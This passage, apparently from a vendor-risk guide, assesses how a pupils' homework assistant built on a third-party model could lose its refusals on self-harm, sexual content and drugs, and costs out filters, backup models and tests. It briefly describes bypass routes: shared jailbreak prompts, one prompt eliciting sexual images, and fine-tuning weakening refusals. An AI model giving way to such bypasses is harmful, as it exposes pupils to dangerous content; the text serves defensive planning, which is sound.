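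Loeb & Loeb suggests asking the vendor to make a good-faith effort to enforce whatever audit rights it has, or to hand over the reports and attestations that the model's provider makes available. These reports tend to cover security. OpenAI's yearly report evaluates its security policies and controls, which matter for pupils' data, but it doesn't show whether the model declines a request for self-harm methods. The company should ask for refusal results by subject, and do more testing of its own if they are withheld.

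### What the EU AI Act gives a builder

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must write documentation for the companies that build on it, keep it up to date and make it available to them. The documentation should enable builders to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the technical means of integrating it and information about the training data. Refusal rates, classifier thresholds and exemptions are not on the list, and the provider may protect its trade secrets.

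Article 25 gives builders more, but only if their products count as high-risk. The builder and any company that supplies a component must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. A builder could use this duty to demand test results or a schedule of safeguards, although the Act doesn't name either.

Builders need that help because they carry the final responsibility. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe working with a bank's software and compliance teams on a checklist for a hiring system built on another company's model. The builder of such a system must show that it complies, but much of the evidence belongs to the model's provider. Punzi and colleagues warn that this can stop a builder from collecting the proof it needs. Open models don't fully solve the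 problem, because a company can have every parameter of a model and still be unable to explain how it reached an answer.

If the homework company sells in the EU, it can ask for the Article 53 documentation now. It probably can't demand an Article 25 agreement while the assistant only helps with homework. If it adds marking, it may need such an agreement once the high-risk rules apply. Before building the feature, it should find out whether its provider would sign one.

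### What regulators expect of banks

Banks have managed this kind of dependence for longer than schools have. In 2023 the main US banking regulators issued joint guidance that covers every stage of a supplier relationship, from planning and due diligence through the contract and ongoing monitoring to termination. They expect the most care where a supplier supports a critical activity. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but it encourages banks to negotiate audit rights, notice of significant changes, control over subcontractors and plans for a supplier's failure.

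The EU has made similar expectations binding. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms need written contracts with their technology suppliers. For critical or important functions, those contracts must include rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier. A bank therefore can't rely on click-through terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's for such a function unless a further agreement adds the missing terms.

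In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late* (Risk.net), risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards. She warns that banks could be caught unawares if they don't track how their vendors use AI.

None of these rules applies to a company that sells to schools, and none covers whether a model refuses harmful requests. But a provider that serves European banks has probably already drafted audit and exit terms, so the homework company can ask for the same text. It can also use the rules' distinction between critical and other activities. It would class the self-harm safeguard as critical and spend most of its budget on it, since it can tolerate an occasional rude joke from the model.

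### Three reserves and their costs

The costs below are illustrative. They assume 10,000 tutoring sessions a week, 20 messages in each, 39 school weeks a year, and staff who cost $400 a day.

**The company's own filter** is the only fallback that keeps working while the main model is in use. It reads each request and answer, and the company decides when it changes. Avoiding false alarms is the difficult part. Pupils would send 7.8 million messages a year, perhaps 500 of them prohibited requests. A filter that caught 450 of those but wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 would also interrupt about 7,800 harmless messages, so roughly 19 of every 20 flags would be mistakes.

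The company can reduce the damage by having a larger model check each flagged message before the pupil sees anything, instead of blocking on the first flag. This would delay about 8,000 messages a year. The yearly fees would come to about $950, at a hundredth of a cent for each first check and two cents for each second one. Staff time would cost much more, perhaps 20 days to build the filter and two days a month to maintain it.

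**A tested second model** lets the company continue if it loses the first, as Fable 5's customers did in June 2026. A second model from the same provider protects against the loss of one version and is easy to set up, because the contract, software and rules barely change. It doesn't help if the provider suspends the company's account. Anthropic can do that if any user breaks its rules, if the law forbids the service, or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts Anthropic off.

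A model from another provider covers those cases, but switching takes preparation. OpenAI's May 2025 terms bar customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent, and the homework company couldn't collect thousands of consents during an outage. The terms also forbid customers to bypass safety measures, so the company needs permission before it runs attack-like tests on the model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider, before switching, whether their promises to customers, data rules and validation procedures require a review. The homework company should do that review in advance.

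The second model may also be more likely to produce harmful content. In the McGill tests, Google's and OpenAI's models produced harmful content through the API far more often than Claude Haiku did. If the only backup from another provider fails the company's refusal test, the company shouldn't use it for open conversation, even when the first model is down. It could instead offer a reduced service with prepared exercises and no free chat.

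The reserve model needs its own regular tests because it can also change or disappear. A host that runs open-weight models may give very little notice; DigitalOcean gives 14 days. The company should also keep its test questions and results in its own storage, since OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its testing dashboard for 30 November 2026. On Claude 4.7 and later models, the company can't follow the advice to test at a temperature of 0, because Anthropic rejects any setting other than the default, so it will have to send each request several times. If it sent 600 test requests five times a month at one cent each, it would pay $360 a year in fees. It would also need ten staff days to set up the reserve model and one day a month to test it.

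**A rule against silent rerouting** limits requests to a list of models the company has tested and requires the software to record which model wrote each answer. Without it, a provider's fallback, a platform's routing or an engineer's forgotten setting could send pupils' requests to an untested model. Greenberg Traurig also suggests checking whether a provider could keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer stops it.

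The rule takes perhaps three days to build, plus two days a year to rehearse a switch by turning the main model off outside homework hours. Its main drawback is that some pupils will see "the assistant can't answer this at the moment" when an untested model would have helped them.

| Reserve | Setting up | Each year | Disadvantage for pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own filter | $8,000 | $9,600 in staff time, $950 in fees | Delays and some wrongly blocked questions |
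| Second model | $4,000 | $4,800 in staff time, $360 in fees | Different and possibly worse answers |
| No silent rerouting | $1,200 | $800 in staff time | Occasional gaps in service |

If the company spreads the set-up costs over three years, the three reserves together cost about $21,000 a year, or just over five cents a session. Most of that is staff time, so a company with a tenth of the sessions would pay about 50 cents a session and might do better to buy a ready-made filter.

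### Assessing the homework assistant

Suppose the company is considering buying Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, through Microsoft Foundry. The older Haiku 4.5 would be a poor choice. Anthropic promised to keep it available only until 15 October 2026, so it could now announce the model's retirement at any time. Haiku 5.5 will stay available until at least 7 October 2027. The company plans no fine-tuning or image generation, and it assumes that Foundry's content filter doesn't cover Claude.

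| Safeguard | Route | Evidence | Warning time | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Customer pressure | Known exemptions for this subject apply only to the approved customer | None promised | Own filter |
| Self-harm | Revision | Refusals can change with a new version, classifiers without one | 60 days for a retirement, none for a classifier | Own filter; a fixed version |
| Self-harm | Bypass | Claude refused every McGill attempt on this subject, but there were few | None; copied messages may show up in the logs within hours | Block the text; turn off free chat |
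| Sexual content | Customer pressure | A reseller could hold an exemption | None promised | Own filter; a look at the deployment's settings |
| Sexual content | Revision | Anthropic's policy bans explicit material outright, so a looser rule would be public | 35 days at the last policy revision, none promised | Own filter |
| Sexual content | Bypass | One prompt produced sexual images on both ChatGPT and Grok | None | No image generation; own filter |
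| Drugs | Customer pressure | A life-sciences exemption might cover drug research, on approved accounts | None promised | Own filter |
| Drugs | Revision | No platform filter, and a policy only on illegal dealing, so the model could answer more without any rule changing | None | Own filter |
| Drugs | Bypass | Biology homework gives pupils a ready excuse to ask | None | Block the text; own filter |
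| All three | Modification | Small, harmless training jobs have weakened refusals in other models | The company decides | The model as supplied |

The bypass evidence for self-harm is weaker than it looks. Even six refusals out of six would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, by the formula for tests without a failure, and the McGill result may not hold for version 5.5. The company's own 300 requests on the subject would be much stronger evidence. The drugs rows are the weakest part of the table, because only the trained refusals protect pupils until the company adds a filter.

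The warning column affects the decision more than the company might expect, because in most rows the company gets no warning and has to discover the loss itself. At 500 prohibited requests a year, pupils send about 13 per school week. If a changed classifier let half of them through, pupils would receive six or seven harmful answers each week. A monthly test would find the change after two weeks on average, by which time pupils would have received about 13 harmful answers. A filter that stopped 90% of these answers would reduce that to one or two.

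### Adding up the routes

For a rough total, the company can guess how likely each route is to cause a loss in a given year. A loss here means that a safeguard weakens enough for pupils to get harmful answers more often than the first tests showed. These percentages are illustrative:

- Customer pressure, 3%. Exemptions have mostly stayed with the customers who asked for them.
- Revision, 15%. The company will probably have to change versions about once a year, and most new versions won't be worse on its subjects.
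- Bypass, 30%. Pupils have time, and one of them can share a working text with everyone else.
- Modification, 2%. The company has no plans to train the model, but plans change.

An average would give 12.5%, which suggests a fairly safe product. But a pupil is harmed if any one route fails, so the company needs the chance of at least one loss. If the routes are independent, that is:

1 − (0.97 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.98) = 1 − 0.566, or about 43%

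The average is misleading in other ways. Adding a fifth route with a 0% chance would lower it to 10%, although nothing had become safer. It also hides which problem to fix. A contract clause that removed customer pressure entirely would lower the total only from 43% to 42%, while cutting bypass from 30% to 10% would lower it to 27%. A builder who averaged the provider's scores across routes might spend months negotiating that clause.

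If the company's own filter cuts the chance of loss through revision to 5% and through bypass to 10%, the chance of at least one loss falls to about 19%. This estimate is cautious because it leaves the other two routes unchanged, although the filter would also catch some of the answers they let through.

| Guesses | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43% | 19% |
| All four halved | 23% | 10% |
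| All four doubled | 75% | 35% |
| Customer pressure at 10% instead of 3% | 48% | 25% |
| Filter cuts bypass only to 20% | 43% | 28% |

The totals change a lot with the guesses, so nobody should quote the 19% to a school as a measured risk. The filter's benefit is steadier, cutting the chance by about half or more in the first three rows, but it depends on the filter's quality. If the filter lowered revision only to 12% and bypass only to 25%, the total would still be 37%, and the company would have gained very little for its money.

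The assumption that the four routes are independent matters less. They could easily be connected, since a provider that gives in to a large customer may also revise its rules more freely. But the total chance can't be lower than the largest single chance or higher than the sum of all four, so it lies between 30% and 50% without the filter and between 10% and 20% with it.

A company that signs three-year contracts with schools should also assess the risk over three years, not one. At the same rates, the chance of at least one loss over that period would be 82% without the filter and 46% with it. The company should therefore plan as if it will lose a safeguard at some point, and judge itself by how quickly it would notice.

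### The decision

The company should accept the model with conditions, because accepting it outright would leave pupils dependent on refusals that can change without notice. Rejecting it would make sense if another provider were clearly safer, but the McGill tests suggest the obvious alternatives are weaker on these subjects. An open-weight model would remove the risk of unannounced revisions, but the company would have to replace all of the provider's monitoring as well as build the filter.

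The conditions are:

1. Before launch, the assistant passes the company's own refusal test through Foundry on each of the three subjects.
2. The filter catches at least 90% of harmful answers in a set that its developers haven't seen, and it reads photographed worksheets as well as typed questions.
3. The provider and the platform give written permission for the monthly tests.
4. A second model has passed the same tests, or the reduced service without free chat is ready to switch on.
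5. Somebody can turn off free chat within an hour, including in the evening, when pupils do their homework.
6. Nobody fine-tunes the model, applies for an exemption or loosens a filter without repeating this assessment.
7. The company checks Anthropic's retirement dates every month, because as a Foundry customer it can't count on an email.

If the filter fails its test, the company should leave out free chat and sell only the prepared exercises until the filter passes. It should do the same if the provider refuses permission to test, because it would then have no reliable way to notice the loss of a safeguard. A missing clause on notice or audits shouldn't by itself stop the launch, as long as the company's own tests and filter work.

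The approval should also have an end date. Anthropic could announce the retirement of Haiku 5.5 as early as 8 August 2027, and 60 days later would be in the first weeks of the school year. The company should choose and test a replacement in June and switch during the summer holidays, when few pupils are using the assistant.
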